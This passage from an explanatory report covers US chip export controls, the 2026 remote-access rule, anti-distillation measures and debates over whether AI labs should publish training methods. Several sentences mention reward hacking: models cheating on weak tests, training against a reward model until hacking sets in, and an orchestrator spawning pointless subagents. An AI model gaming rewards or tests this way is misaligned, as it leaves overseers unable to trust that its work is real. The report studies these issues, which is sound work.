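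In January 2025, Amodei wrote that the H20 was less efficient than other chips for training but more efficient for generating text, and he wanted the government to ban its sale to China. The Wire China article also called for restrictions on the H20, because running models was becoming more important to their capabilities. BIS has since begun to take memory into account. Its January 2026 policy for the H200 excludes chips with a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes per second or more.

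### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could legally rent chips they weren't allowed to buy. BIS had concluded in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, as *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains. The House of Representatives had already passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

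The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule that took effect on 19 November. Suppliers now need a licence to provide advanced chips if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will use them to give certain foreign companies more than 12 million TPP of computing power. The rule covers companies that are headquartered, or whose parent company is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. More than 20 countries are under such an embargo, including China, Russia and Iran.

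Morrison Foerster explains that linked data centres count as one if they share work as a unified whole. The requirement also applies if a data centre starts serving such customers after receiving its chips. Data centres that did so before the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees an unusually high risk that someone will pass them on. Stan notes that American companies operating there are exempt if the exporters file monthly reports. The recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies are also exempt. The rule formally abolishes the AI Diffusion Rule, including its controls on model weights.

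*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the restrictions aim to keep companies in countries of concern from using American chips to train advanced models. The threshold of 12 million TPP, or about 758 H800s, still leaves room for a fair amount of training. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning for R1 used only 512 H800s (about 8.1 million TPP), which is under the threshold, but pre-training V3 took 2,048 (about 32 million TPP).

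In a year, 758 such chips could repeat R1's training 45 times, starting from a downloaded base model. A run with a hundred times as much compute would take them more than two years. The rule therefore does little to stop a lab from adopting the method DeepSeek published, but it could make that method much harder to scale up.

Labs may find ways to do more below the threshold. TPP does not measure memory, and 12 million TPP equals either 758 H800s or about 5,000 H20s. On the assumptions in the table above, the H20s could generate nine times as many tokens. The H20 may even be slow enough to be exempt from the licence requirement. A lab could also rent from several unconnected data centres to generate rollouts, since that work needs little communication between sites. Officials would have to decide whether to treat those sites as linked.

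Early criticism focused mainly on how the government made the rule. BIS said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". The government also skipped the usual public consultation before the rule took effect, though it is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster thinks some of the rule's claims about whether earlier rentals were legal are open to challenge, and suggests that companies comment on the threshold and on how officials will add up linked sites.

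The week before, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that the Commerce Department was late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chair, John Moolenaar, welcomed the rule as an important step.

### Delays at Zhipu and Moonshot

A week after the rule took effect, Reuters reported that tighter restrictions were starting to affect Chinese labs (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026). Two people familiar with the matter said Zhipu had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, in November but had not done so. One of them said American companies' increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were part of the reason, and expected the new rule to push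 the release from the end of 2026 into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases. It expects that gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all access to computing power overseas, according to people familiar with the matter.

The training methods are still public, while the supply of chips and of frontier models' outputs is shrinking. This is an early test of the three explanations of how followers keep up. Chinese labs should slow down only a little if methods matter most, and fall further behind if compute or copying matters most.

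The report about GLM-5.5 fits the copying view. It suggests that Zhipu was still relying on American models' outputs in late 2026, even though it knew the published methods and had its own strong reinforcement learning programme. But the claim comes from one anonymous person, who said the safeguards were only part of the cause of the delay. GLM-5.5 is also about four times the size of Zhipu's previous models, and a project that large could easily run late for other reasons.

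Moonshot's expectation fits the compute view, but it is a forecast about a complete cutoff, which had not happened. The rule can't have caused GLM-5.5 to miss its November date, since existing customers still had most of their 90 days left. People close to Chinese companies might exaggerate the harm, either to influence American policy or to excuse a late product.

Zhipu's GLM-5.4, released on 23 November, also fits the efficiency view. Zhipu built it on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says GLM-5.4 matches models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters and attributes its performance to a new design. If independent tests confirm this, better methods made up for at least some of the difference in scale.

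A longer interval between Moonshot's releases would have a noticeable but limited effect on the capability gap. Suppose each of its models is five months behind the frontier at release. The lag then grows until the next release, so it averages eight months if Moonshot releases a model every six months and 11 months if it releases one every 12 months. Other Chinese labs would release models during some of the time in between, but each new model might also be further behind at release.

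Results over the next year should be more informative, because the two restrictions take effect at different times. American labs had already strengthened their safeguards by November 2026, while many data centres can keep serving Chinese customers until February 2027. Delays at Chinese labs before February would suggest that losing copied outputs had slowed them down. If the delays begin only afterwards, the loss of chips is the likelier cause. The comparison will be imperfect because some data centres may turn Chinese customers away early. Rental prices for Nvidia's B300 chip had already fallen 7% between the end of October and late November, and The Business Times reported that Asian data centres were looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones.

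### Measures against distillation

Supporters of action against distillation see the technique as a way around the chip controls. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, argues that China copies the abilities of American models instead of using scarce chips to train its own. Representative Pat Harrigan thinks China may be deliberately staying 6 to 12 months behind, at 5 to 10% of the cost, until American companies run short of money (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). His theory is speculative and doesn't fit well with Liang's complaint about the chip embargo.

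On 23 April 2026 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued a memorandum, NSTM-4, on distillation campaigns. It commits the administration to sharing information about the campaigns with American AI companies, helping them develop defences and exploring ways to hold foreign companies accountable. It imposes no penalties. Michael Kratsios, who heads the office, predicted in the memo that models built on "such fragile foundations" would become less reliable as defences improved, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*. If Reuters' source is right, the trouble with GLM-5.5 is an early sign that defences can at least cause delays.

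The main bill is H.R. 8283, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) explains that it would give the government 180 days to identify foreign companies that have extracted abilities from American models. The government would then publish a list of them. Officials would vote on whether to add each company to the Entity List, which restricts its access to American technology. The president could also choose whether to freeze the companies' assets, which would leave room to bargain with them.

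The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April 2026, a week after its introduction. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimates that it would cost about \$35 million through 2031. Just Security wrote that Congress might add it to the annual defence bill. The bill had not become law by 15 November, when Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) urged Congress to pass it. If it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

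Two other bills would help American companies defend themselves. In October 2026 Harrigan and Representative George Whitesides proposed that the standards agency NIST write voluntary guidance on preventing distillation attacks. The other bill would let AI companies share more information about such threats, according to the Office of Rep. George Whitesides' *Reps. Whitesides and Latta, Sens. Schiff and Banks Introduce Bipartisan Bill*. Companies now hold back because they are unsure what antitrust law allows competitors to tell each other. Defense One reports that the intelligence agencies' September advisory also recommended more sharing between companies, better detection, and changes to how models respond to suspicious users.

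Critics of H.R. 8283 say it would burden American businesses. Cloud companies would have to screen customers for links to listed labs, and industry groups have complained about the cost. Freezing a lab's assets could also create legal problems for American companies that have built products on its open-weight models. Just Security supports the bill but takes these concerns seriously, and recommends that the government give companies time and exemptions to limit the disruption.

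Another difficulty is deciding what counts as an attack. Developers routinely distil models for legitimate purposes, and Johnson notes that NIST would first have to separate attacks from the ordinary sharing that has helped open models improve. Writers, artists and media organizations are also suing American AI companies for allegedly training on their work without permission, which makes it awkward for the AI companies to object when others train on their models' outputs.

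Penalties for named companies may also do little to slow the spread of abilities those companies have already acquired. Just Security cites an analysis which found that other Chinese labs pick up extracted abilities from published designs and open-weight models, without querying an American model themselves. The Entity List also has a mixed record. The Commerce Department added Zhipu to it in January 2025, and Zhipu has since released GLM-5.2 and two further models. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be about six months behind the frontier.

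## Whether labs should publish their training methods

Export controls restrict chips, and the main distillation bill would punish companies that copy American models' outputs. Neither stops a lab from publishing its training methods, and much of what followers know about reinforcement learning comes from what labs chose to publish.

### What labs publish and what they keep private

Publishing a method and releasing weights are separate decisions. Moonshot explained how it trained Kimi k1.5 but did not release the weights. OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss but said little about its reinforcement learning. The table covers both decisions.

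| Developer | What it has published | What it has kept private |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Outline of o1's method (2024), gpt-oss weights (2025) | Algorithm, rewards, data and settings |
| Anthropic, Google | General descriptions of their reasoning models | Methods and weights of those models |
| Meta | CWM and ScaleRL research (2025) | Method and weights of Muse Spark (2026) |
| DeepSeek | R1's weights, algorithm, stages and, later, many settings (2025) | Training code and most of the data |
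| Moonshot | Detailed reports on Kimi K2.5 and K3, with weights (2026) | Reinforcement learning code and tasks |
| Alibaba | Qwen3's weights and four-stage pipeline (2025) | Weights of Qwen4-Max (2026) |
| Allen Institute for AI | Weights, data, code and reports for Tulu 3 (2024) and OLMo 3 (2025) | Very little |

OLMo 3 is one of the most complete releases. The institute also published versions of the model from intermediate points in training, so an outsider can rerun one stage with a single change and compare the results.

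Google, by contrast, has become more restrictive about publishing. It published the transformer in 2017, but by April 2025 its AI lab DeepMind had imposed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers on generative AI and required several approvals before publication, according to *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), which summarizes a Financial Times report. One DeepMind researcher said they could not imagine the company releasing the transformer papers now (Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025)). According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers also said that DeepMind had held back work showing weaknesses in Google's models and in OpenAI's.

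Companies have become more secretive in general. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 questions about their data, computing, models and policies. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, close to the 2023 average of 37. Meta's score fell by 29 points and OpenAI's by 14. Some of the change may be due to the 2025 index's many rewritten questions and newly added companies. Meta also issued no technical report for Llama 4, and Google published its Gemini 2.5 report late (Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*).

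The index is a poor guide to who shares training methods, since only three of its 100 questions concern training stages, objectives and code. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30 points, although all three had published useful work on reinforcement learning. Mistral was in the bottom group, which averaged 15, even though it explained that year how it had trained Magistral.

Some companies that used to release the weights of their best models have stopped. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published an essay titled "Open Source AI is the Path Forward" in July 2024, but Meta kept Muse Spark closed. In November 2026 Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max, which has 2.4 trillion parameters, without releasing its weights (Stan 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). It had already kept Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3.7-Max closed while releasing less capable models from the 3.6 series, according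 to *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*.

Alibaba promised to open smaller versions of Qwen4 (Deccan Chronicle's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026)). By 4 December it had released one with 35 billion parameters, about a seventieth as many as the flagship (TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026)). Moonshot still releases the weights of its best models, but it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro with a launch post instead of a technical report. These are only two companies, and others have become more open. According to Epoch AI, Baidu was committed to closed models until R1 succeeded, and it cited that success when it released ERNIE 4.5.

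### The case for publishing

When a lab publishes its method, outsiders can check its claims and find its mistakes. Because DeepSeek had published the formula for GRPO, for example, Liu and colleagues could work out that it penalized long wrong answers too lightly. Lewis Tunstall, who refereed DeepSeek's paper, said in a *Nature* news article that it becomes very hard to evaluate whether a system poses risks if labs don't normally share much of their training process.

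Knowing what a developer rewarded in training helps regulators choose what to test, since they can try only a small sample of situations. For instance, if a developer rewarded a model for writing code that passed a weak set of tests, regulators have a reason to check whether the model cheats when tests are weak. They can still test a model without knowing how it was trained, and CAISI measured the cyber skills of Chinese models this way.

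Safety researchers also need training recipes they can run to study how reinforcement learning changes a model's behaviour. DeepSeek reported how long it could train against a reward model before reward hacking set in, and Moonshot described the rewards that could have led its orchestrator to create pointless subagents. Other labs can use these reports to avoid or study the same problems.

Open data makes such studies more reliable. In the Spurious Rewards experiments, random rewards improved a Qwen model, but outsiders could not inspect Qwen's pre-training text to find out what the model had already learned. They can search the pre-training text of OLMo 3.

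Supporters of secrecy can answer that safety researchers don't need the newest recipe, since R1's published method is good enough for studying reward hacking. That is probably true of many experiments, but the results may not apply to a model trained on hundreds of kinds of long tasks, and only the labs that train such models can check.

Publication also lets more people build and study AI. Lambert notes that researchers in the United States and China did much of their work on Llama when it was the best open model, and now do it on Qwen. He thinks governments that want their own AI industry will have to start from open models. He also thinks companies still lack good public recipes for adapting a model to a narrow task. But a lab can't choose who reads its paper, and a recipe that helps a university or a hospital is equally useful to a military rival.

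Leading labs also benefit when smaller labs publish, because they can adopt the published methods, as Meta did with MiniMax's CISPO. But this gives a leading lab little reason to publish its own methods, since it can read the smaller labs' papers whether or not it publishes.

Chinese labs have different incentives because they build on each other's designs. A lab that publishes an improvement may get a better version back from a competitor. Lambert thinks American companies could do little to compete if this sharing led to a breakthrough, though he says it might make no difference in the long run. Alibaba's decision suggests that sharing becomes less attractive once a company has a flagship model it can sell.

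### The security case for secrecy

*Lock Down the Labs*, an essay in Leopold Aschenbrenner's online series *Situational Awareness*, is the best-known case for secrecy. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published it in June 2024, three months before o1 was released. He argued that protecting training methods was even more urgent than protecting weights. Stealing GPT-4's weights would not have helped China much, he wrote, but labs were already developing the methods for far more capable systems, including reinforcement learning.

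Aschenbrenner estimated that American labs' secrets could be worth a 10- to 100-fold increase in compute. By comparison, he thought export controls raised Chinese labs' computing costs about threefold. He also wanted a longer lead for safety, because a lab one or two years ahead can slow down when a system looks dangerous, while a lab only one or two months ahead would be under extreme pressure to keep going.

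At the growth rate assumed earlier, the lag formula puts a leader with a tenfold advantage in effective compute about 10 months ahead. Secret methods would extend the lead to 20 months if they multiplied that advantage by 10, and to 31 months if they multiplied it by 100. But the best Chinese models have been about five months behind at release. Either the leaders' secrets help less than Aschenbrenner expected, or followers have found or stolen them, or copied outputs have made up the difference.

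Secrecy could matter more if it covered the whole field. Fogelson and colleagues assume in their model that every developer benefits from better algorithms, but they acknowledge that secret methods could slow developers with small budgets. Suppose a developer with a fixed budget gains 1.4-fold a year from cheaper hardware and 2.8-fold from better algorithms. Its effective compute grows a hundredfold in 3.4 years. If only half of the algorithmic progress (on a logarithmic scale) reaches it, the same growth takes 5.4 years, and if none does, 13.7 years. Secrecy would only delay the developer, but a delay of several years would matter a lot to anyone worried about dangerous abilities spreading.

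Aschenbrenner's historical example is the atomic bomb. Before the war, the physicist Leo Szilard urged his colleagues to stop publishing on nuclear fission, and most refused at first. In 1940 Enrico Fermi found that graphite could work in a reactor, and he kept the result secret. German physicists had measured impure graphite, so they decided to use heavy water, which was scarce.

Secrecy is less effective for reasoning models than it was for Fermi's graphite result. Nobody outside Fermi's circle could see that graphite had worked, but OpenAI sold access to o1 and published charts of its progress. Any lab that releases a product shows its rivals that the approach worked. Secrecy should work better for improvements that customers can't see, such as a way to train the same model with fewer chips.

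Another objection is that tighter security slows down research. Aschenbrenner accepts this but thinks the country would be better off with tighter security even if it slowed progress by 10%. A single lab has little reason to accept the slowdown if its competitors don't, so he expects the government will have to step in.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), lists 44 ways to obtain a lab's methods. Experts consulted for the report rated human channels, such as spies or employees who talk too freely, as highly feasible for every kind of attacker. The report also defines five levels of protection. The first two are ordinary good practice, and the third adds programmes to catch disloyal staff. The top two, which protect against the most capable states, require isolated facilities, government-standard vetting and limits on researchers'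 travel and communication.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not say which level of protection labs should choose. They conclude that strictly protecting methods interferes with daily work more than strictly protecting weights does, because methods exist in conversations, documents and people's memories. They note that a model's weights can reveal some of the methods behind it, so a lab that releases weights gives up part of its secrecy.

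### How long a secret lasts

OpenAI hid o1's training method, yet Google released a reasoning model after 98 days and DeepSeek published a working method after 130. DeepSeek needed only a method that worked as well as OpenAI's, which may still be secret. OpenAI has never published o1's algorithm or rewards, so outsiders don't know how closely the training of DeepSeek's R1 resembles o1's.

Under American trade secret law, a company can sue someone who steals its training method but not a rival that works it out independently. The law protects information that is valuable because it is not generally known, provided its owner takes reasonable precautions to keep it secret. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that information others can readily ascertain does not qualify.

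There is no public evidence that DeepSeek got o1's method from leaks. DeepSeek was already working on reinforcement learning for mathematics in February 2024, and Moonshot published a similar method on the same day as R1. Aschenbrenner might still reply that leaks helped DeepSeek. He claimed in 2024 that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets and that outsiders could learn some of them at parties in San Francisco.

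The remaining parts of a recipe are harder to guess:

- **Settings.** The *DAPO* team had to improve on plain GRPO before it could match DeepSeek's results, probably in part because DeepSeek's first report left out details.
- **Data and environments.** A rival can't reconstruct thousands of tasks and checking programs from a conversation. It has to build, buy or steal them.
- **Failed attempts.** DeepSeek saved other labs time by reporting that tree search had not worked. A lab that keeps its failures private leaves its rivals to repeat them.

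Secrecy about these details probably delays a follower by weeks or months for each new method, though nobody has measured the delay. It could be longer now than it was for R1, because training on long tasks depends more on environments and less on a formula. Short ideas are the easiest secrets for a departing employee to take, since they can be remembered without taking any files. California won't enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Aschenbrenner thinks labs could still protect such ideas, because only a few dozen people need to know the details of each breakthrough. He points out that trading firms keep their strategies secret even though an employee could give one away in an hour.

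AI systems that do research may further shorten the time a training method stays secret. A follower could have such a system try thousands of combinations of settings, or read a rival's launch post and test possible explanations. The follower would still need chips for the experiments and access to a capable enough model, which leading labs may not provide. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 researchers gave a clear answer on whether labs would release models that can do AI research. Half expected labs to keep them internal, and 20% expected a public release. If labs do keep them internal, the leaders could discover new methods faster than followers rediscover the old ones.

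The interviewees also mentioned pressures against secrecy, including the need to earn money from the models, leaks by insiders and a culture of boasting about progress. Even a boast helps rivals see which approach is worth their time.

### Delay, review and partial publication

A lab can delay publication instead of choosing between openness and secrecy. Suppose a follower would need $T$ months to find a method itself and the lab publishes it after $D$ months. Publication then saves the follower at most

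$$\max(0,\ T - D)\ \text{months}$$

DeepSeek took 4.3 months after o1's release to publish a comparable method, so it would have saved no time on the main idea if OpenAI had published its own after a six-month embargo. Publishing after about six months therefore gives rivals little help with methods they can already infer from a lab's products, and it still lets researchers outside the leading labs read the work. It helps rivals more with details they cannot infer. If a follower would need a year to find such a detail, publishing it after six months would save them the other six.

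Delaying publication also lets a lab change its mind, because it can publish a withheld method later but can't withdraw one that others have read.

Review before publication could separate harmless methods from dangerous ones if reviewers can tell them apart. GRPO would have been hard to judge, because in February 2024 it was a way to save memory when training a maths model with 7 billion parameters, and few reviewers would have seen a security risk in it. Company reviewers may also have the wrong motives. Sherwood News' account of DeepMind suggests a commercial review can hold back unflattering results, which outsiders need most. The head of Iris.ai, a European startup, warned that DeepMind's rules would stifle innovation (The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025)).

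A lab could also publish its safety findings without its full training method. It might report that a certain kind of reward led a model to cheat, how often this happened and what stopped it, while keeping the tasks and settings private. Much of DeepSeek's account of reward hacking would have been useful without those details.

But readers would have to trust findings they couldn't reproduce. Wan and colleagues found that companies already publish many evaluations with too little detail for outsiders to repeat them, and that no company adequately discloses how much its training data overlaps with its tests. Giving outside inspectors confidential access to the code and data would help, since they could publish their conclusions, but other scientists still couldn't build on the work.

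Of these options, publishing after a short delay seems the best default for methods that rivals could soon discover on their own. Permanent secrecy is easier to justify for data, environments and efficiency gains that a product doesn't reveal, but outsiders most need these to reproduce a lab's results.

### Legal limits on restricting publication

The US government has little power to stop a company from publishing a training method. Its export regulations generally don't apply to technology and software that anyone can obtain without restriction. They also exempt fundamental research, meaning research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results the researchers intend to publish and are free to share. Even the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have controlled the weights of some advanced models, didn't cover published weights.

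The exemptions for published information don't cover methods that a company keeps private. The government could add these methods to its control lists and require a licence to send them abroad, but a company could then escape the control by publishing them, unless Congress or the Commerce Department also changed the exemptions.

A broader ban would probably conflict with the First Amendment's protection of speech. American courts are especially suspicious of rules that require permission before publication. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required a licence to publish encryption code online. An appeals court panel ruled for him in 1999, treating the code as speech. The court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, but the government loosened the rules before the court could decide. In 2000 another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First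 Amendment protects source code.

Nuclear weapons are the main exception. The Atomic Energy Act makes information about their design secret by default, even if a private citizen works it out. In 1979 the government used the act to get a court order against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The order blocked the article for about six months, until a newspaper published similar information and the government dropped the case. A judge might accept a similar ban on a training method that led directly to catastrophic harm. A ban on a general method like GRPO, which people also use to teach models mathematics, would be much harder to defend.

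The government has more control over research it pays for, since it can classify the work or attach conditions to the contract. But those powers would affect few of the labs in the table. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already keep their most valuable methods private, and American law can't stop DeepSeek or Moonshot from publishing theirs. An American ban would mostly restrict universities, the Allen Institute for AI and companies such as Nvidia and Prime Intellect.

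### Limits on research under an international agreement

Scher discusses much stronger restrictions, as part of an international agreement to halt the development of artificial superintelligence. Progress in AI depends on compute, algorithms and data, so an agreement that limited only compute would weaken as algorithms and data improved. Scher concludes that governments may have to restrict research too, and asks how they could verify that others were complying, but does not settle which research to ban.

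It lists 28 mechanisms. Eight target secret projects, 12 apply to organizations known to do high-risk work, five check how known chips are used, and three limit the spread of dangerous models or knowledge. These five bear most directly on publication:

| Mechanism | What officials would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Review before publication | Check high-risk organizations' results for banned research, perhaps automatically | Researchers can hide results or publish them anyway |
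| Review of research plans | Screen projects before they start | It is hard to predict what research will lead to |
| Limiting the spread of algorithms and data | Help labs secure what they already know | Short secrets are hard to protect, and others can rediscover them |
| Intelligence gathering on unknown groups | Search papers and other public sources for signs of banned work | Careful violators leave few public traces |
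| Review of training for new methods | Inspect the code that runs on monitored chips | Secret clusters escape inspection |

As precedents for reviewing papers, Scher cites the Atomic Energy Act and the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets the government block the publication of patent applications that threaten national security. International nuclear inspectors already search the scientific literature for signs of undeclared work.

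The review of training code would allow methods that were already known, so labs could still use anything published before an agreement. This gives governments that expect to want a halt a reason to discourage publication early. The drawback is that they would have to restrict useful research years before anyone had agreed to stop.

Small experiments are the hardest to police. Researchers developed about half of the innovations in Barnett's earlier catalogue with less computing power than eight H100s, and Scher calls clusters of that size "effectively undetectable". Reinforcement learning research may be even harder to monitor. Barnett covered only pre-training but suggested that developing methods for later stages, such as reinforcement learning, might take less compute. The small experiment behind Dr. GRPO is consistent with that suggestion.

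Scher expects a ban to work better than these numbers suggest. Most researchers and companies would obey the law, investors would leave, and total effort might fall to 1–10% of its earlier level, though Scher calls this figure speculative. Violators would also need larger clusters to test whether an idea works at scale, and inspectors would be more likely to find those. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance the frontier, so governments could keep track of many of them.

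Barnett warns in *The Closing Window* that some of them might move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and that governments might not let foreign inspectors into their secret programmes. AI that can do research would make the problem worse, because a violator would still need chips but not experts. Scher also worries that governments could misuse the mechanisms to suppress legitimate research or political opponents. Relying on whistleblowers carries little of that risk, and Scher thinks that whistleblowers, together with intelligence gathering, are probably the best way to find secret projects.
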